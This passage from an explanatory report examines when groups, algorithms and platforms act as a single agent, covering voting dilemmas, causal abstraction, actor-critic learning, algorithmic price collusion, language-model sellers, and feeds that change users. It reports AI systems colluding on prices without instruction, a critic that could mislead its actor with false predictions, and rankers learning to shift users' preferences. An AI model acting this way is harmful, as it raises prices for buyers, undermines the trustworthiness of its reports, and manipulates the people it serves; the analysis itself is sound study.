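Each manager's answers are consistent, but the committee accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". List and Pettit described and generalised this problem, the discursive dilemma, in a 2002 paper that became a main reference point for a large literature, according to *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of their later book *Group Agency*. Someone who treated the committee as a single agent would wrongly expect, from its acceptance of P and Q, that it would launch the ranker.

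The same thing can happen when a conclusion requires either of two grounds rather than both. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* uses an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. The appellant gets a retrial if the court votes on the conclusion, but not if it votes on each ground and derives the conclusion from the results.

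So a group agent needs a procedure to restore consistency, and different procedures can turn the same opinions into opposite decisions. We can't work out what the court will decide from the judges' opinions alone, which List and Pettit take as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right. They generally prefer voting on each premise.

Critics reply that members can vote dishonestly. Ben opposes the launch. If the committee votes only on P and Q, his honest answers let both pass, and the ranker launches. If he votes against P, even though he believes it, P fails by two votes to one and the launch is off. The committee now officially believes that watch time does not rise, although two of its three members think it does. We can't explain this by treating the committee as an agent, but we can easily explain it by what Ben wants. Some critics conclude that we should drop group agents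 from our explanations. Ben's vote supports a weaker conclusion, that the procedure works only if members answer honestly or have no reason not to.

A firm can avoid the dilemma by giving each candidate ranker a single score and launching the highest scorer, instead of voting on statements. The scores put all the candidates in one order, so the firm can't contradict itself like the committee. To set the scores, somebody still has to decide how much watch time makes up for one complaint.

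### Predicting a group with a single agent

Outsiders often cannot see how a group reaches its decisions, so Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond judge groups by their behaviour (*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, 2026). This report's working definition of a collective agent follows theirs. The members need no leader and can want different things. The paper's possible examples range from an improvising jazz band to a market of buyers and sellers.

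The prediction has to hold both for past behaviour and when somebody intervenes. The paper makes this precise with causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple model gives the same results as a detailed one.

We can model a country in two ways. The detailed model contains every citizen, and the simple one contains a single decision-maker called "the country". To compare them, we need two translations. One turns a detailed outcome (how each citizen voted) into a simple one (what the country did). The other turns a change to the citizens, such as a tax that makes each a little less keen on driving, into a change to the country, such as a slightly weaker taste for driving. We can then forecast the tax's effect either by working out how all the citizens react and translating the result, or by translating the tax first and working out what the single decision-maker would do. The simple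 model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if the two forecasts agree for every change that the translation covers.

In symbols, the condition is:

Pr(τ(V) after y) = Pr\*(V\* after ω(y))

V stands for the detailed variables and V\* for the simple ones, while Pr and Pr\* are the probabilities in the two models. The intervention y changes how the detailed variables depend on one another. The function τ (tau) translates outcomes, and ω (omega) translates y. The equation must hold for every y that ω covers, including no change at all. If the detailed model can settle into several different outcomes after y, the simple model must allow the same ones. The abstraction is also "strong" if every possible change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

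The group is a collective agent if the decision-maker in the simple model always picks the option with the highest expected value of some fixed quantity, given how everything else works. As with the broken thermostat, this test is too easy to pass if the quantity can be anything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing differs between at least two settings of the rest of the world.

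### The actor and the critic

Reinforcement learning provides a very clear example of two components that together have a goal neither has alone. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analysed a version that makes only one decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that the decision is which post to put at the top of a feed. The post affects the state of the world, here whether the reader is calm or angry, and the state affects the reward, which is 1 if the reader replies and 0 otherwise. The holiday photograph leaves the reader angry with probability 0.2 and the quarrel with probability 0.7. Calm readers reply with probability 0.1 and angry readers with probability 0.6. A critic that has learned all this makes these predictions:

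- Photograph: (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.20
- Quarrel: (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.45

Training scores the critic on the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward, so a high reward does not in itself improve its score. The actor takes the action with the higher prediction and is scored on that prediction, whether or not the reader replies. Neither maximises replies on its own, but together they maximise them by putting the quarrel first.

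Now suppose that anger starts to discourage replies, so that calm readers reply with probability 0.6 and angry readers with probability 0.1. With a frozen critic, the actor would keep choosing the quarrel. Once the critic relearns, it predicts a reply probability of 0.50 for the photograph and 0.25 for the quarrel, and the actor switches to the photograph.

The pair also adapts when posts start to affect mood differently. If the original reply rates held but the photograph became the post that usually made people angry, the actor would soon choose the photograph. The pair therefore selects posts for their effect on the reader's mood, because mood leads to replies, even though neither member's score includes mood.

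An analyst who draws the wrong diagram can easily miss this. Kenton and colleagues discuss one that seems reasonable, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is part of the machinery. The standard rules for reading incentives off such a diagram lead to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. A diagram with two agents avoids that mistake, but the rules cover only single agents. Kenton and colleagues therefore also drew a coarser diagram, with one agent whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward. This diagram gives the right answer, but they did not explain what justifies using it.

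Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model, and that its agent maximises the reward. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after the two actions, 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states, 0 and 1. The critic predicts s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ for action 0 and s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀ for action 1, and the actor takes the action with the larger prediction. A single agent that wanted the reward would compare the same two expressions, so it would choose the same action whatever the four probabilities are.

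The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, even for the action the actor does not take. A real critic learns mostly from what the actor has tried, so it may keep underrating a kind of post the feed no longer shows.

The proof also assumes that the critic takes the actor's behaviour as given and does not try to steer it. In the original example, the critic could reduce its error by steering the actor. The lowest achievable average squared error in predicting an event of probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for replies to the photograph and about 0.25 for replies to the quarrel. Suppose the critic predicted 0.20 for the photograph and, falsely, 0.10 for the quarrel. The actor would always choose the photograph, so the false prediction would never be tested and the critic's average error would fall. The pair would then stop maximising replies, much as the committee's beliefs went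 wrong when Ben voted against a statement he believed.

### A shared goal is not enough

Two agents with identical goals can fail to be one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They each receive 2 if both choose 1, receive 1 if both choose 0, and receive nothing if their choices differ.

For example, two teams at a platform might earn the same bonus for return visits and be deciding whether to move to a new format that works only if both adopt it. If both use the old format and one team switches alone, the payoff falls from 1 to 0. The teams can get stuck with the old format even though both would do better with the new one. A single manager who controlled both choices would always pick the new format. The detailed model, with two separate teams, has two stable outcomes, while the simple model, with a single manager, has only one, so the teams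 do not count as one agent.

The two teams would count as one if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt, because each would then move to the new format and expect the other to follow. Anticipating each other's reactions would make these teams act as one, but in the earlier example it would have given the critic a reason to mislead the actor. Whether a group acts as one therefore depends on how its members respond to one another as well as on their goals.

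### Countries that vote on pollution

Real groups will rarely match the one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group can approach it. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen's payoff is:

a × (own country's pollution) − b × (own country's pollution)² − d × (world pollution)²

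People gain from some pollution at home, gain less from each extra unit, and lose from the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers reduced a for many citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then calculated how much every country would pollute when nobody could do better by changing their own vote.

They then tried to predict the same results from a simple model, in which each country is one agent with a payoff of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries' goals, and tested it on 500 others. They compared the simple model's predictions with a forecast that pollution would not change.

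They repeated this with three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their payoffs, a system of payments gives them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total payoff for its citizens. Under median voting, the country chooses the middle of the levels its citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen in each country is picked by lottery to choose the level.

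| Voting rule | Error, each country as one agent | Error, forecast of no change | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is mainly a check that the method works. The sum of the citizens' payoffs has the same form as the country's payoff, so the country is one agent in this model. The small remaining error comes from fitting the network. The median result is more informative because no formula guarantees it. It suggests that a country can behave almost like one agent even though its voting rule does not add up payoffs.

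A country with a random dictator has no settled goal until the lottery is over, so a model that assumes one cannot predict much. The 9.3% increase means that the network did worse than a forecast that ignored the changes, probably because it had fitted some of the lottery's randomness. It does not mean that such a country is the opposite of an agent. The researchers take the result as a sign that the translation is hard to learn for this rule.

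The forecast of no change is also easy to beat. A network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without attributing a goal to the country, might have done as well as the one-agent model. The same problem arose with the product team, whose choices fitted the rule "keep the higher number" as well as they fitted a desire for clicks. The simulation is a proof of concept and, by the paper's own account, favours simplicity over realism. Still, the citizens were the same throughout, and only the rule for combining their votes determined whether their countries resembled agents, which fits List and Pettit's emphasis on procedure.

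### Parts that never adapt

In some cases, we can rule out a collective agent without simulating anything. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if every part of a group follows a fixed rule, the group is not a non-trivial agent. They need three conditions:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- No part ever changes its rule, whatever happens to the rules of the other parts or of the outside world.
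- The simple model keeps all the information on which the group's behaviour depends, so that it never treats two different situations as the same.

The proof considers any change to the outside world. By the second condition, each part still responds to a given situation exactly as it did before, and so does the group. By the third, the simple model's responses don't change either. A non-trivial agent must respond differently in at least two settings of the world, so the group can't be one.

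The condition about information prevents the common mistake of reading a change in the mix of users as a change in the ranker's policy. Suppose a frozen ranker puts quarrels first for people who have replied to something this week and photographs first for everyone else. If the share of repliers rises from 30% to 60%, so does the share of feeds with a quarrel at the top. An observer who records only "a user opened the app" would wrongly conclude that the ranker's policy had changed.

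A million frozen rankers are therefore no more of an agent than one. But this result covers only parts that respond to nothing. It does not cover parts that adapt to the outside world while ignoring one another, and it stops applying as soon as engineers retrain a single model. To argue that the diffuse system is not an agent, we have to look at how its adaptive parts fit together.

### One firm's loops

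A platform's prediction model and its weighted sum work together much like the critic and the actor. Retraining rewards the model only for accuracy, and the sum only sorts posts by the model's predictions. Neither part maximises engagement on its own, so we can't find that goal by inspecting them separately. But together they put the posts that draw the most weighted reactions first, which makes them roughly one agent with that goal by the behavioural standard.

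The whole firm is a harder case because its teams can want different things. The sacrifice test is useful here because it checks whether any member would give up its own gain to raise the total. Suppose the feed team earns its bonus from watch time and the advertising team from revenue, and one more advertisement per screen cuts watch time by a minute a day but raises the firm's profit. If the advertisement goes in, the firm has acted as one agent would. If the feed team can block it, "the firm maximises profit" predicts the wrong outcome, and we do better to treat the teams as separate agents.

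X's software contains a small sacrifice of this kind. When the program that places advertisements reorders the ranked posts, the feed loses some predicted engagement, presumably for the sake of advertising revenue. Staff built the system so that this program overrides the ranker. It still counts as a sacrifice, because the test is only whether a member's gain gives way when the total would benefit, and the member need not be loyal or even aware.

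Firms can produce such sacrifices by having managers order them, paying bonuses to compensate the losing team, or holding a launch review that scores every change on one company-wide measure. Such a review is also the kind of procedure List and Pettit require. How well it works will differ between firms. Notifications are a likely place for it to fail, since a team that earns its bonus from opened alerts can keep sending more until people switch off all alerts, including those other teams rely on.

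Creators and advertisers also adapt to the ranking, but they mostly fail the sacrifice test. A creator who knows that readers are tired of quarrels has little reason to stop posting them while they still bring in more readers than other posts would. We can predict what creators and advertisers will do better from their own reach or sales than from the platform's profit.

### Rival platforms

Between rival platforms, no manager can order a sacrifice and no shared budget can pay for one. We can see what difference this makes by reusing the form of the pollution payoff, with five platforms in place of five countries and invented numbers:

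profit = 80q − 15q² − Q²

Here q is the number of notifications that one platform sends each user per day, and Q is the total from all five platforms. Each notification adds 80 to the platform's payoff by bringing people back to the app. Notifications also annoy the platform's own users, which lowers its payoff by 15q². When people's phones buzz all day, they start to ignore every app, which lowers each platform's payoff by Q².

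| | Notifications from each platform | Profit for each platform |
|---|---|---|
| Each platform maximises its own profit | 2 | 0 |
| One agent maximises total profit | 1 | 40 |
| Four platforms send 1 and the fifth does what suits it best | 1 from the four, 2.25 from the fifth | about 26 for the four, 65 for the fifth |

The last row shows the sacrifice test. When all five platforms send 1, a platform that deviates gains 25 and costs each of the others about 14, so by staying at 1 it would sacrifice its own gain to keep the total profit higher. If each platform acts only in its own interest, they all end up at 2 and make no profit. A single agent that wanted to maximise their total profit would avoid that outcome.

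The group can still appear to pass the adaptation test. Suppose people become twice as sensitive to the total number of notifications, so that the shared cost rises from Q² to 2Q². The rivals all cut back from 2 to 1.6. Someone who looked only at the direction of this response might conclude that the group was protecting its total profit, but a single agent with that goal would have cut back from 1 to about 0.6.

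However, one goal predicts the five rivals' behaviour perfectly. It is to maximise the sum of their profits, counting the shared cost once instead of five times. This sum is highest when each platform sends 2, or 1.6 if the shared cost doubles. Game theorists call a situation with such a function a potential game. By the behavioural standard, the rivals are therefore a collective agent whose goal is to maximise this sum. But no platform pursues that goal, and the platforms make no profit when the sum is at its highest. Maximising the sum is just another way to describe each platform ignoring the harm it does to the others.

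So if we say that a group acts as one agent, we also have to say what its goal is and check that this goal predicts the group's behaviour better than rival goals do. It would be alarming if the platforms jointly maximised their profit or their hold on people's attention. But saying that they jointly maximise the odd sum adds nothing to what we already knew from treating them as competitors.

List and Pettit's standard is harder for rival platforms to meet because nothing in this example combines their separate judgements into a joint one. If one platform concludes that angry replies drive people away and another concludes that they keep people coming back, each can act on its own conclusion without a committee or common score to settle the disagreement. A trade body that set binding rules for its members would change this on the matters it covered.

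Self-interest can look like sacrifice in the sacrifice test. A platform might give up a gain today because it expects its rivals to retaliate otherwise, and so lose nothing in the long run. Rivals who restrain one another this way can behave like a single agent for as long as the threat works. We need evidence from markets to tell whether pricing programs can reach such restraint without communicating. To distinguish sacrifice from self-interest, we would have to remove the threat and see whether the restraint lasts.

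### Acting in step

People usually argue that the platforms are one agent by pointing out how alike they are, but competition can also make them alike. After TikTok succeeded with short videos, for example, Instagram and YouTube both added feeds of them. We would expect these launches from companies trying to take one another's users, since each had its own reason to copy a successful rival. The launches therefore don't show that a single system decided to shorten everybody's attention span.

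Things can act in step without influencing one another. On a hot afternoon, thousands of thermostats across a city switch on air conditioners within the same hour because they are all responding to the same heat. If we cool one building, its air conditioner switches off, but the neighbouring ones keep running.

Platforms respond to one another, but that doesn't show that they act as one agent. If a court banned one of the five platforms in our example from sending notifications, each of the other four would send about 2.1 instead of 2, because people's phones would be quieter. A single agent that maximised total profit would also send more from each of the remaining four, about 1.14 instead of 1. An observer therefore couldn't tell competition from a common purpose by the increase alone. They would need to know how many notifications to expect under each arrangement, or to find a platform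 that holds back when doing so helps only the others.

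## Check whether separate algorithms coordinate without communicating

Pricing is the best-measured case of possible coordination among programs that exchange no messages. A seller's restraint in competing is directly visible in its price. In a simulated market, economists can also calculate what sellers would charge if each considered only its own interests, and what a single owner of them all would charge. The programs may still have plenty of information about one another, since a pricing program can usually read its rivals' prices and respond.

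### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each seller maximized its profit for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. In every period, each seller's program picked one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and it stored only the two prices from the previous period. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the program kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for the total future profit from charging each price after each pair.

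The programs use a method called Q-learning, which corrects one estimate after every period:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and δ, the weight on the next period, was 0.95. Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78 and one cuts its price to 1.58, which earns it about 0.35 that period instead of 0.32. If its old estimate for this cut was 6.40 and its highest estimate for any price it could charge next is 6.10, the new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.36. The estimate fell even though the cut raised the seller's profit that period, because it also includes the profit estimated for later periods. Unlike a myopic ranker, this program can give up a gain now for a larger one later.

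The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 such markets until neither program had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 periods in a row. On average, the sellers' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. That figure stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of experimenting. When both sellers settled on the same constant price, it was most often 1.78, about a fifth above the competitive level. With three sellers, profits ended up 64% of the way to the monopoly level, and with four, 56%.

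To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, usually by about 13% if the price had been 1.78, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall more than 95% of the time. Economists call such a response a punishment, and many use the word "collusion" only for high prices that punishment sustains.

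Two further experiments support that interpretation. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, not far above the 12% that the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, gained only slightly more than that.

Learning typically took 850,000 periods at the middle of the range of settings, which is about 19 months if prices change every minute and over 2,300 years if they change once a day. But prices began to rise much sooner, and firms could train their programs in simulation before using them.

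### Threats or incomplete learning

Two sellers' pricing programs may keep prices high for either of two reasons, and buyers pay the same in both cases. The programs may have learned an agreement, in which each seller would lose by cutting its price because of how the other would respond. Or a cut would be profitable but neither program has discovered this, so both are failing to compete.

To tell the two apart, we can freeze one seller's program and calculate the most profitable plan the other seller could follow against it, including plans with repeated price cuts that take the frozen program's responses into account. If no plan earns more than keeping the current price, the rival's responses are holding prices up. If one does, the seller is missing a profit that a better competitor would take.

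Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, made this calculation for 1,024 pairs of programs in a copy of the same market. The original findings held up. The average price was about 1.775, and prices again dropped and recovered after a forced cut. They then froze the programs and ran further checks.

| Check | What a learned agreement would lead us to expect | Result |
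|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one period | The cut loses money | It lost money in 92% of pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival has little reason to punish | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Face a rival that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then never again | The seller keeps its price high | 77% of sellers undercut within four periods |
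| Pair sellers from separate runs | Prices stay fairly high | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level |
| Calculate the best plan against the frozen rival | No plan earns more | The best plan earned 17.5% more on average |

A forced one-period price cut loses money because the seller then goes straight back to its old rule and gets caught in a price war. A seller that planned for its rival's responses would usually do better. The programs don't find such plans because they have almost stopped experimenting by the time their rivals' behaviour settles. Many of their estimates for other prices are based on a few early trials.

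The recovery of prices is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks. A frozen pair can be in only 225 situations, and each situation always leads to the same next one, so the sequence of prices must eventually repeat. In 89% of pairs, every starting point led to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Tables of random numbers also returned to their old prices 70% of the time, though more slowly. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same pattern, with 92% of their markets returning from every starting point, and interpreted this as cooperation restarting.

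Some of these checks prove less than others. A real agreement could call for a price cut after any surprise, even a price rise. Members of two real cartels might also fail to cooperate after a swap if their cartels had agreed on different prices. But prices collapsed just as far when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swapped sellers between pairs that had settled on the same price. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners and let the programs keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% and then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

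In other studies, programs also reached high prices without punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which programs with limited exploration reached high prices even though they stored too little information to make a threat. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning sellers can settle permanently on high prices without punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which prices fell to the competitive level when myopic programs could also update their estimates for prices they had not charged. Better information should lower prices if poor learning kept them high, but not if each program had already learned that a price cut would lose it money.

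Calvano and colleagues, however, found that profits tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly, which is odd if high prices come only from too little exploration. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they met the original stopping rule, the best plan's advantage shrank from 17.5% to 10.4%. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also reports an interpretable pattern of rewards and punishments in more advanced programs. The evidence on simple Q-learning therefore favours the view that both programs fail to compete and that their threat deters only crude price cuts. Such a pair would also do badly by the standard for a collective agent, since a single owner would not cut one price when the other moved towards the monopoly price.

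### Language models as sellers

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that sellers could plausibly use language models, because the models can work from written instructions without long training in a particular market.

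*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises the experiments of Fish and colleagues, in which language-model sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level. They exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to coordinate. Slow trial and error, which might explain the Q-learning result, cannot explain this one. The models' written plans mentioned a concern about price wars, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation kept them from cutting prices. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high prices went.

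*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that results depend on the models and prompts used. Two patient copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini raised prices 57% above the study's benchmark, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1. When a prompt told patient models to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices ended up 29% below the benchmark. Pairing a large model with a small one did not reliably help buyers, because the small model could follow the large one's high price.

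Two copies of one model also share their training, which presumably included much business advice against price wars. Both may avoid cutting prices because of that advice, without responding to each other. An experimenter could check by giving a model a rival that never reacts to price cuts, and enough time to notice. A model that had kept its prices up only to avoid retaliation should start to undercut the rival, whereas one following a general habit might not.

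Riedl tried to measure coordination in groups of language models directly in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the task. Ten models each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They aren't told how many others there are or what the others propose, only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 50 and the total is 55, the total drops to 45 when all ten models lower their numbers by 1, and returns to 55 when they all raise them again. The group would reach the target if only five models lowered their numbers by 1, so its members have to respond differently from one another while still working towards the same total.

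Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that a group carries jointly but no member carries alone. For example, if two people each toss a coin, we can't tell whether the coins match by looking at only one, but we can by looking at both. Groups with the plain prompt showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between members. A prompt to think about the other agents made the groups' behaviour much more stable. Performance improved only when members were both aligned and different enough to complement one another. Synergy alone is therefore poor evidence of a common purpose. In this task, the experimenter also supplied the common purpose by scoring the total.

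In July 2026, by contrast, many AI agents being tested worked together by exchanging messages. Each was already an agent, so the incident does not show that mindless parts can combine into an agent.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, whose prices are public. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) had no data on which stations used pricing software, so it looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote that paper, list the four signs it used: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer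 of 2017, around the time such software became widely available.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of them would adopt it. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters might subsidise the software for all its stations, however good their managers were.

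Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted it than where none had, and they did not rise where only some had.

This is good evidence that the software softened competition, but it doesn't show how. Where every station had adopted the software, stations responded faster to a rival's price cut but not to a rival's price rise. This looks more like punishment than the behavior of the Q-learning programs, which cut prices after either. Part of the result follows from the method, because the researchers had used response speed to help identify adopters, but that would not explain the difference between cuts and rises. However, ordinary competitors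 also match a rival's price cuts.

In an early draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, and took this as a sign that the programs had learned to collude. But a shared failure to compete can also develop gradually as programs stop experimenting, so the delay fits both explanations.

Brown and MacKay describe a third possibility in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. A seller gains little from a price cut if it knows that a rival's faster program will respond almost immediately, so prices can stay high without collusion in the usual sense. In their model, everyone's prices can rise when just one firm has the faster program, but in the petrol data, margins stayed the same when only one of two rivals adopted. The model also allows high prices when every firm has fast software, which fits the data. Deciding between these explanations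 would require running the stations' actual programs and calculating whether the best undercutting plan would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues note that courts and competition agencies could demand the programs and run this test.

### When rivals share a supplier

Rival petrol stations may also have bought the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations across Germany adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Assad and colleagues could not observe who supplied each station, so some of the rise in margins may have come from a shared supplier rather than from separate programs adapting to one another.

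A shared supplier is central to the litigation over RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords based on the rents and occupancy rates they enter. Tenants allege that the recommendations also drew on competing landlords' confidential data and that this kept rents artificially high, as Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* explains.

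In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement between RealPage and the US Department of Justice, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using landlords' non-public data to help their competitors set rents. North Carolina's own case was still open at the time.

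On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which 41 property companies will pay tenants a total of $359.9 million. The companies deny breaking the law. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, treats the case as finished, but Realtid reports that it continues against RealPage and other defendants. The court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, so the settlements do not establish that the software raised rents.

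Even if the tenants' account is correct, we still don't know whether the landlords acted as one. If the software used everyone's data but recommended the rent that was best for each landlord separately, the landlords would have better information about one another but would still pursue separate goals. If it instead raised the rent one landlord charged because this would help its other clients, it would be a single optimiser setting prices for many owners. We could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the software's recommendation for a building changed when a competing building became a client, while all the data stayed the same.

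Similar coordination can happen in advertising auctions. The 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues cites a study by Decarolis and Rovigatti of agencies that bid on behalf of several competing advertisers. Sharing an agency lowered what the advertisers paid, at the expense of the platform that ran the auction.

### From prices to feeds

The pricing experiments show that programs can reach an outcome that benefits all the sellers even if nobody has agreed to anything and the programs never exchange messages. The lack of an agreement or messages therefore doesn't rule out coordination between rival platforms. But the experiments also show that we cannot infer an agreement from such an outcome, because the programs may have failed to find a better move.

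Feeds are also harder to coordinate than prices. A pricing program can read a rival's price as soon as it changes, but a platform may not notice that a rival has changed its ranking, because it usually cannot see the rival's ranking weights and every user gets a different feed. The platform's own experiments may take weeks to show an effect on return visits. We also have no benchmark, like the competitive price, for how a feed would look if each platform acted alone.

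Coordination also need not make feeds more aggressive. In the earlier notification example, the rivals sent more notifications than a single agent would have, so platforms that colluded over notifications might send fewer. If platforms compete for attention by increasingly intrusive means, that is some evidence that they are not colluding over it.

Showing many advertisements on each screen is a closer equivalent to charging a high price. A platform could attract users by showing fewer, but all the platforms might earn more if none did. To show that the platforms had learned to coordinate, we would need evidence that one that cut its advertisements would lose money because of how its rivals responded. If it would lose money even when they didn't respond, ordinary self-interest would explain why it kept the advertisements.

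## Work out whether the system gains by changing people

A platform can raise its clicks without coordinating with anyone, either by finding items that suit its users better or by changing the users so that they click more. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, compare changing people to a bar owner giving out free salted snacks to make customers thirsty so they order more drinks. They imagine a feed algorithm that learns to sell more energy drinks by disturbing its users' sleep. The company running the feed need not intend this.

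### Russell's argument

In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the bolder claim that feed algorithms, which usually maximise the probability that a user clicks, do so by changing what people like rather than by showing them what they already like. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes him: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so an algorithm could get more clicks by pushing users towards extremes. In his BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in a New Statesman review (2021), he says that the algorithms have already learned to do this.

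The argument treats being predictable and clicking often as the same thing. A user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but gives the platform no clicks. A ranker's prediction model would do very well with such users, because it is scored only on accuracy. But predictability helps a system that maximises clicks only when the user also strongly likes something. Suppose one user clicks half of all sports items and half of all political ones, while another clicks 10% of sports items and 90% of political ones. The feed gets an average of 0.5 clicks per item from the first user whichever kind it shows, but 0.9 from the second by showing only politics.

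Russell's argument also combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Changing people would raise clicks, so an incentive exists.
- The system has learned to act on that incentive.
- The system has in fact changed people.

A system can fail to learn a behavior that would benefit it. It can also change people without benefiting, as when a feed full of recipes turns someone into a keen cook who spends less time on their phone. To show that a system acts on an incentive to change people, we need evidence that it would choose differently if its choices could not change them.

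### An example with ten impressions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user starts in a neutral state, in which they click varied items with probability 0.50 and inflammatory ones with probability 0.45. Each inflammatory item has a 0.2 chance of permanently moving a neutral user into a heated state, in which they click inflammatory items with probability 0.80.

Over ten impressions, meaning ten items shown, varied content earns 5.0 expected clicks. With inflammatory content, the user is certainly neutral at the first impression, still neutral at the second with probability 0.8, at the third with probability 0.8², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of 4.46 impressions in the neutral state, which leaves 5.54 in the heated state:

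(4.46 × 0.45) + (5.54 × 0.80) = 6.44 clicks

| Expected clicks | Varied items | Inflammatory items |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ten impressions | 5.0 | 6.44 |
| Ten impressions, if items could not change anyone | 5.0 | 4.5 |

For a neutral user, a myopic ranker compares the two numbers in the first row and picks a varied item. But if engineers run an experiment in which some users get only varied items and others only inflammatory ones, and choose the variant with more clicks after ten impressions, they will choose the inflammatory one. This can happen without anyone planning to anger people or knowing that the users changed.

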